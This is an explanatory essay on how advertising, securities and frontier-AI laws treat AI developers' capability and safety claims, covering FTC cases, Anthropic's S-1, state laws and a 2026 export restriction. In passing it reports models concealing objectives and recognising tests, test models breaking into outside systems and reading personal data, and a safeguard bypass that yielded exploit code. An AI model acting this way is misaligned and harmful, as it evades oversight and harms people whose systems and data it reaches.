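The fourth step makes the law stricter than a ban on lying. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company knew its claim was false, or even that the claim is false. A company that guessed correctly has still broken the rule. How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect.

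Suppose a developer sells a model for filtering email. "A brilliant assistant for your inbox" is puffery, vague praise that no reasonable buyer treats as a fact, so the developer needs no evidence for it. "Catches 95% of phishing emails" is measurable, so the developer needs a reasonable basis for it. "Tests show that it catches 95% of phishing emails" is also a claim about the developer's evidence, so the developer must have tests with that result. An engineer's estimate or letters from satisfied customers would not be enough, even if the true rate is 95%.

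The tests must also fit the claim. If the model caught 190 of 200 emails, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 91% to 97%, which may be precise enough for an ordinary buyer. But if all 200 emails came from one company's archive, the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on anyone else's email, and testing more emails from that archive wouldn't help.

The line between puffery and a factual claim isn't always clear. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which looks like a boast, but published the phrase with a table in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored higher on an index of intelligence. A buyer who took "most intelligent" to mean the best test results could argue that the table contradicts the phrase.

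OpenAI's comparison of Astra's and Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores raises a different problem, because OpenAI disclosed the change of harness only in a footnote. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and fine print that buyers are unlikely to read doesn't correct a misleading headline. OpenAI could answer that the people who choose models for companies do read footnotes.

### Workado's 98%

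In 2025, the FTC applied these rules to a measurable claim about AI. Workado, a small American company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The complaint also explains how the gap could arise. Workado told customers that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. Even if the tool reached 98% accuracy on academic papers, that result couldn't support a claim about the texts most customers wanted to check.

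Workado settled without paying a fine, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. A company that breaks such an order risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In an earlier case, the FTC said that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000.

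A developer must have evidence for its claims but doesn't have to publish it. For example, Anthropic's unpublished test of whether models can rediscover known flaws could support its comparison of Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5. The FTC can demand such records, so it can check some claims that readers can't. It would still need staff who could recognise an unfair test harness.

### The FTC inquiry and the eight-state suit

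CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the FTC opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 into the risk that the companies' technology may pose to consumers, and confirmed the inquiry on September 30. The Indian Express quotes a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the FTC would examine whether the companies had broken the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The newspaper notes that the same laws cover misleading the public about what a product can do, but doesn't report that the FTC suspects any developer of this.

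A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a company's AI agents broke into a hospital's records, the FTC could call the company's lack of precautions unfair without citing any advertisement. The inquiry could therefore end in a large case against a developer without anyone examining its capability claims.

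The FTC's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic also cover some marketing materials, along with documents about security incidents and safeguards and content about the companies' privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With these records, the FTC could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew at the time. A claim that had a reasonable basis in May might have lost it by August, after an incident showed that the safeguards had failed.

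The same source said that the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives and later send demands to third-party AI companies. Engadget doesn't name those companies, but they could include outside evaluators, whose unredacted findings would be valuable evidence. The inquiry and the subpoenas are not accusations of lawbreaking.

Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws. Engadget's report, published the day after they filed, mentions no particular statement about capability or safety at issue, and no court had ruled on the suit at that point. State consumer laws generally resemble the FTC Act, but they often let a state seek a penalty for each violation from the start, whereas the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the number of violations could be very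 large.

Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions another suit, in which a coalition of advocacy organisations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. As described, the suit concerns what the companies built, not whether they advertised it accurately. The developers' own warnings would help the plaintiffs show that the companies knew of the danger.

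### When a rival objects

Consumers can't sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, the US federal law that also covers trademarks, but competitors can. A competitor has to show that an advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact about either company's product, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it hurt the competitor's sales or reputation. If the statement is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people. If it is true but misleading, the competitor usually needs a survey or similar evidence that buyers misunderstood it.

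A competitor that sues over an advertising claim must prove that the claim is false, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser had no evidence for it. If the advertiser said that tests prove the claim, though, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't support it. A developer that gave its own model five times the budget of a rival's in a test would therefore be safer in court if it had written "our model is better at finding flaws" than "tests prove that our model is better at finding flaws."

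OpenAI's edits to its Astra launch post show why such suits are unattractive. If the later figure of 83% for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 was right, OpenAI had originally understated a rival's score by five points, which may have been a literally false statement. But Anthropic would have had to show that the difference affected buyers before OpenAI raised the figure. Suing would also have let OpenAI's lawyers demand records of how Anthropic tests its own models.

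European law is more demanding about comparisons. Under the EU's directive on misleading and comparative advertising, a company may compare itself with a rival only objectively and on features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser that leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where and how they can readily check them. A developer that claimed to beat a rival on an unpublished internal test would have trouble meeting this condition. ARC Prize's published code and replays would make its scores easier to defend, although its hidden tasks would still be a problem. A developer that advertised the one benchmark out of twenty on which it led could also have trouble showing that the comparison was representative.

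The United Kingdom has kept similar rules. Its advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority applies, requires companies to hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. The authority can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't impose fines. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

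The closest thing to a ruling on an AI capability claim comes from the National Advertising Division, an American industry body. In June 2025 it reviewed Microsoft's advertising for the assistant Copilot, including a claim that 67% to 75% of users said it made them more productive. The division found that the study behind the claim measured whether people felt more productive, not whether they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Following such recommendations is voluntary, and this one didn't involve a comparison with a rival's model. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised the fourfold productivity gain its own staff reported in a survey.

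### What companies owe investors

To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company knew of the error, and usually don't have to prove that they read the statement. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defense.

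For statements elsewhere, such as launch posts, interviews and later reports, investors mostly sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. They must prove that a false or misleading statement about a material fact was intentional or seriously reckless, that they relied on it and that it caused their loss. If shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflected the statement and that investors relied on the price, so an investor doesn't need to have read the launch post.

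In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't make a company liable for a misleading statement under Rule 10b-5. The omission must turn something the company did say into a half-truth. A publicly traded developer that never mentioned a failed safety test would therefore be in a better position than one that wrote "our models passed our safety tests" and left out the one they failed.

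The SEC has used these and related rules against "AI washing", the exaggeration of a company's use of AI. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Case | The claim | What the SEC said was true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | The investment adviser used AI and its clients' own data to choose investments | It did not have this ability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | The company was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
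| Presto Automation, January 2025 | The company's voice system made human order-takers at drive-throughs unnecessary | People had to intervene in most orders | No penalty |
| The founder of Nate, April 2025 | The shopping app used AI to complete purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | Fraud charges; he had raised more than $42 million |

These cases were about whether AI did the work, and none depended on a benchmark score. Presto's case most resembles disputes over the most capable models, because its false statement was about how much people helped. Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview found flaws, nearly all of them without human steering, and readers can't check that for themselves either. Counting the Presto orders that a person had to finish is simple, but honest people could disagree about whether choosing the target and designing the search counts as steering.

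The fines against Delphia and Global Predictions would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. Its share sale raised $81.3 billion, about 200,000 times the two fines combined. Liability to its own investors is a greater risk for a large developer.

### "We believe" and "we expect"

Companies often put "we believe" in front of a claim, which changes what an investor must prove. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's registration statement, the Supreme Court described three ways an opinion can lead to liability under Section 11. First, a company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion. Second, it can be liable if the sentence contains a false fact, as in "we believe our model is safest because we tested it for six months" when the tests took two weeks. Third, it can be liable if it left out facts about how it formed the opinion, leading investors to assume the opinion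 had a stronger basis than it did. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

Investors can't sue simply because an opinion turned out wrong, or because the company knew of some evidence against it. Reasonable people expect an opinion to rest on mixed evidence.

Anthropic's August risk report is a useful test of this rule, although it wasn't part of a registration statement. Suppose Anthropic had written in its S-1 that it believed AI was speeding up its research less than twofold, but had left out the doubts it recorded in the private version of the report. An investor could argue that the sentence implied more confidence than the company had, and that crossing the twofold threshold would have triggered costly safeguards. Anthropic could reply that its best estimate was below two. The investor's argument would be stronger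 if the private report also recorded that staff had objected to publishing the sentence.

Since 1995, US law has shielded listed companies from private suits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements if the company identifies them as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which investors have no earlier forecasts to compare with the new ones. Courts can still find that specific warnings made a forecast in an IPO document unlikely to mislead, so a cautious company includes many such warnings in its S-1, the registration statement for the offering.

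Warning about a future risk doesn't excuse a false statement about the present, and the warning can itself mislead if what it warns of has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned investors about possible privacy failures when, according to the suit, it had already discovered one. A developer warning that its models "may" escape a test environment should therefore say so if they already have.

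### Anthropic's S-1

In June 2026, Anthropic announced the confidential draft filing for its IPO under Rule 135, which limits such a notice to bare facts about the planned sale. The notice was a few sentences long and made no claims about Claude. SEC rules let a company continue its ordinary product news for customers during this period, so Anthropic also kept publishing launch posts, which are written in a very different style.

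The public S-1 followed on October 26. Many of the claims reporters quoted from it concern the business and the economy more than any particular model. According to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "we believe" AI will transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that the company cited the research firm IDC's estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's global economic impact through 2031 and said it was probably too low. Under *Omnicare*, an investor would struggle to sue over either statement, because Anthropic has expressed the same view for years and nobody can yet prove it wrong.

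A phrase about Claude's customers is more exposed to legal challenge. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the filing as describing "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Speed of adoption is measurable, at least in principle, but supporting the claim would take comparable data for every other technology that companies have adopted, including the spreadsheet and the mobile phone. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought in at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 30, which shows that adoption is wide but not that it was the fastest in history. A court might still dismiss the phrase as puffery.

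Two statements are closer to capability claims. The first, as reported in Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), is that Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's capabilities. Outside tests support the part about capabilities, especially for writing exploits. But the statement is also about Anthropic's motives, and it could mislead if another reason, such as a shortage of computing power, had mattered just as much. Only internal records could show whether one did.

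The second appears among the risk factors, the part of an S-1 that lists what could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. JDN's *Clients tricheurs, jet privé, fourmis* (2026), an article that Claude wrote under the editors' supervision, gives the filing's figure as more than 90% of the company's code in September. The figure serves as a warning to investors that Anthropic may lose sight of what happens in its own systems, but it also advertises Claude to anyone who buys programming tools. Its accuracy depends on what counts as code written by the models. The share could be much lower if code that a person had rewritten were excluded.

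### What the risk factors concede

The risk factors in Anthropic's filing take up 93 or 94 pages, by different counts, compared with 38 in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Several concern the tests on which developers base their safety claims. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which Anthropic wrote that models may detect when they are being evaluated. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to Nolan, the public filing adds that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

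The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a related warning that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also told investors that AI's contribution to its own research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". If models pass on flaws to the models they help build, those flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

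When Anthropic says that a model hasn't reached a threshold, it relies on tests that, as it told investors, may miss abilities and that the model may recognise as tests. An investor who read the S-1 could hardly claim to have been misled about these limits. A customer who read only a launch post might have a complaint if the post presented the safety tests as conclusive, and the customer's lawyer could use the S-1 to show that the company knew about these limits.

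Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* highlights another admission by Anthropic, that many customers choose it for its reputation for caring about safety. That would make it hard for the company to argue in court that its safety claims are immaterial to buyers. Xataka also notes that each warning in the prospectus protects the company if things go wrong and serves as advertising to a bank or insurer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

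Anthropic largely avoided Alphabet's mistake of describing a past event as a mere possibility. According to Xataka, Anthropic's filing reports that an error left four models connected to the internet during tests, and that they entered other organisations' systems without permission, in sessions of up to 34 hours. One model found a password, made itself an administrator and read someone's personal data. Anthropic was also careful not to promise that its safeguards will block misuse. It describes them as "designed to" do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

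The blogger thezvi read the same document as an understatement. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI as mostly routine. The page count doesn't settle whether he is right, because much of the risk section is repetitive. An investor suing over understated danger would have to point to a fact that Anthropic knew and left out, which would be hard to do on the basis of thezvi's complaint because it concerns emphasis.

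### After the shares began trading

Anthropic's shares started trading on November 19. In a public message that day, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei credited staff with having "enabled us to build the most capable AI systems". He also promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

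The first statement is probably puffery, though someone could compare it with benchmark rankings from the day it was made. The second is a promise, and breaking a promise isn't fraud unless the speaker never meant to keep it. Investors could compare the promise with Anthropic's S-1, which, according to Wang and Soni, describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development by itself. The promise and the filing are compatible if Anthropic can release models often and still finish its safety work on each. Internal emails about a rushed release would be strong evidence that it can't.

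A company may also have to correct or update its earlier statements. Until a registration statement takes effect, the company has to amend it when important facts change. Anthropic filed an amendment on November 2 with its third-quarter results, including an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). After the registration statement takes effect, many courts recognise a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when the company made it, once the company learns of the error. Courts disagree about whether a company must also update a statement that was right when made but later became misleading.

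The difference matters for benchmark scores. If a listed developer discovered that a grading bug had inflated a score that investors cared about, the score was wrong from the start and the duty to correct could apply. If a rival released a better model, the developer's claim to be "the best" was still right when made, and most investors would know that such claims go out of date quickly. Explanations of incidents are harder to classify. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a critic's statement that Anthropic told Congress its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. The earlier view might have been an honest opinion if the company had merely changed its mind, but its statement to Congress was misleading if its logs already contradicted that view.

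### Senator Warren's letter and the question of a suit

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after the S-1 became public. Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) reports that she asked ten questions and set a deadline of November 3. Her main worry was that index funds would have to buy the shares, so people saving for retirement would own them without choosing to. She also wrote that it was "difficult to trust existing safety tests and evaluations" after models had broken through security controls, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns*.

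On November 18, Senator Warren said that Anthropic "fails to answer for the potential threats" to people's retirement savings and the financial system, and called on the SEC to protect investors, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. She objected that the danger Anthropic had disclosed was too great for ordinary savers, but didn't identify a false statement in the filing. The SEC can't easily act on that objection, because US securities law mainly requires companies to disclose risks and lets investors decide whether to take them.

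Neither Moran nor The Tech Portal reports a shareholder suit in their accounts of the listing. There was little reason to bring one under Section 11 while the price stayed high. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50. For someone who still holds the shares when suing, the damages per share are roughly

damages = (price paid, up to $83) − (value when the investor sues)

An investor who bought at $111.50 and saw the price fall to $90 would have lost $21.50 per share but could recover nothing. If the price fell to $60, the investor would have lost $51.50 per share and could recover at most $23. At $23 per share, the total for all 980 million shares in the offering would be about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that something other than the false statement, such as a general fall in AI stocks, caused part of the drop.

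Investors suing under Section 11 would also have to show that their shares were sold under the registration statement they say was misleading, because the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that the section covers only those shares. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If those shares didn't come from the offering, someone who bought on the exchange that day can't easily tell whether the seller was an employee or a person who had bought in the offering at $83. Large funds that received shares directly in the offering can prove where theirs came from, so they would be in the best position to sue.

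## Frontier AI laws and government action

Consumer and securities laws protect people who buy a model or shares in its developer. The European Union and three American states have also passed laws about the harm the most powerful models could do to everyone else. These laws require developers to describe the risks of their models, and they punish some false descriptions.

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share most of its wording.

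### Who must publish what

The state laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later fine-tuning. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. In that report, a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, and doesn't have to publish prompts, numbers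 of runs or margins of error.

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer must publish a summary of its training data but need not publish its technical documentation, which it gives to the authorities only on request.

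A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet the Act's requirements, and those that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and to publish summaries when needed to reduce risk. Offensive cyber ability is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Their methods for eliciting a model's capabilities must be at least state of the art, and in most cases they must also use independent evaluators.

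| Law | Start | False statements it penalises | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | About catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
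| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | The same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 for fines on developers of general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York entries follow the amendment that replaced the original act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the signed amendment as the law's final version. The amendment lets a new office in the state's financial regulator demand further reports, so New York could later ask for more detail about tests.

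Legislators in New York and California lowered the maximum penalties before their laws took effect. New York's earlier limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and California's was $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the maximum rises with the developer's turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a violation.

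### What counts as a false statement

All three states prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. They also prohibit a large developer from misleading people about whether it follows its framework.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

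- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The definition also leaves out risks from information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

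The ban covers overstating risk as well as understating it. A company that knowingly exaggerated its model's ability to cause a catastrophe, perhaps to impress customers, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk, though an attorney general might not pursue such a case.

There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a company sincerely reports that its model can't help make a biological weapon, after asking it only ten easy questions and stopping when it refused to answer. A court could still find the statement unreasonable, because a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. The reasonableness requirement resembles the rule that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for their claims.

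### Three statements under the four laws

A hypothetical large developer makes three false statements about a new model. It announces a score of 90% on a coding benchmark when the correct score is 75%. It writes that the model can't attack a company's network by itself, although its own tests show that it can. It also reports that it tested the final version against its biological weapons threshold, although nobody ran the test.

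| Statement | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated coding score | No | Only if the company repeats it in answer to a formal request |
| Understated cyber capability | Only if it concerns a catastrophic risk and the exception doesn't apply | Yes, if the company tested the model inadequately or misled the Commission in answer to a formal request |
| False claim that it ran a threshold test | Yes | Yes, if the Act required the test or the company repeats the claim in answer to a formal request |

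The state laws do not cover the coding score because it is not a claim about catastrophic risk. The score could matter if the company used it in a published risk assessment, but a score that is too high would usually make a model look more dangerous. None of the four laws covers the score when it appears in a launch post. Customers, rivals and investors would have to rely on the older laws against false advertising and securities fraud.

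Whether a false cyber statement is covered depends on how much damage the attack could do and how much people would help. A false claim that a model "can't attack a power grid unaided" is probably covered, but a false claim that it "is no better than the last model at helping hackers find flaws" probably isn't, because the cyber part of the definition requires an attack without meaningful human oversight. Even the GTG-1002 campaign might not qualify, because people approved the main steps and lawyers could dispute whether a few minutes of review was meaningful oversight.

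The developer in this example knew its own test results, so it couldn't claim good faith. More likely, a developer would understate a model's ability because it didn't test thoroughly enough. Under the state laws, an attorney general would then have to deal with the good-faith exception. Under the EU AI Act, the poor testing can itself be a violation, whatever the company told the public, because the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them. The Commission can also demand access to the model and run its own evaluation.

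A developer's claim to have run a threshold test that never took place is the easiest case. It is a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk and follows its framework, and the developer can hardly believe it in good faith. The staff who assess these risks are the most likely to know, and SB 53 bars developers from punishing them for reporting a violation to the attorney general. Developers that redact a document they must publish also have to keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist.

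A smaller frontier developer could make all three statements without a penalty under the state laws. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to it, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. None of the three laws gives members of the public a way to sue over a false statement that misled them. New York and Illinois expressly rule out such suits. Wilson Sonsini notes that California has no such provision but also leaves civil penalties to its attorney general.

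### What Illinois adds

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

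The auditor checks compliance with a section of the law that includes the ban on false statements. An auditor who found no record of the biological-weapons test would therefore have to report a material deviation. But the law doesn't require the auditor to rerun any test, so the developer could pass the audit if it had run a bad test and described it accurately.

Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A machine-readable format would help tools like Evaluation Cards collect and compare what developers report.

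### Enforcement so far

Only California and the EU could have penalised a developer under these laws in 2026, because the main duties in New York and Illinois start later. The best-known allegation under California's SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on February 5, 2026, and as a precaution treated it as having High cyber ability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions.

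OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said those safeguards are required only if a model has both High cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that its tests had not shown the second ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework even if nobody gets hurt, so the Midas Project didn't have to show that the model was dangerous. But a company that writes an ambiguous rule can argue that its reading was reasonable, and it can later change the rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to answer outside complaints, so the lack of a lawsuit wouldn't mean that OpenAI's reading was right.

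On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. It can start by formally requesting documents or information from a company. Such a request is not a finding that the company broke the law, but the company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently repeats a misleading score from a launch post in its answer.

### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

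The American government's strongest action against a model in 2026 didn't use any of these laws. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

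Officials have said little in public about the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but didn't explain what military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

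In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global's account of his testimony includes no test results or comparison with rival models.

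The most detailed description of the evidence is in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company under restriction. It traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and did not mention the exploit code.

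Anthropic tested other models and said that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also said that all eight models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. If this is right, the report showed that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, but not that the gap exposed any unusual capability.

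These tests have the same weakness as other developer-only claims. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts each model got, or whether it pointed them to the faulty code, as AISLE had done with its small models. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, so it can't rule out that someone could extend their method to reach more of the model's abilities. Anthropic said that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but that is a claim of absence. The company accepted that someone would probably find one eventually.

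The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests), which it said stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but his statement included no measurements.

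The order makes sense as a response to a dangerous ability only if the underlying model was unusually good at cyberattacks, its safeguards could be bypassed, and the bypass gave access to the dangerous skills. Public evidence supported the first point, mostly Anthropic's own statements and outside tests of the earlier Mythos Preview. Amazon's report supported the second. Nobody has published evidence for the third, though the government may have had private results, especially since Anthropic says officials had helped test the safeguards before the launch. But as far as the public can tell, Anthropic's description of its models' abilities and a modest bypass were enough to take a product away from all its users before anyone had shown that the bypass exposed the dangerous ability.

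This was easy because Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Kessler said that such letters don't require the review by other departments that licence applications go through. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on June 23, a week before the government lifted the restrictions.

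Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model, and that applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. But it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and proposed a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first criterion on that scale is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what other tools, including weaker models, can already do. If officials had applied the scale in June, they would have had to compare rival models before acting.

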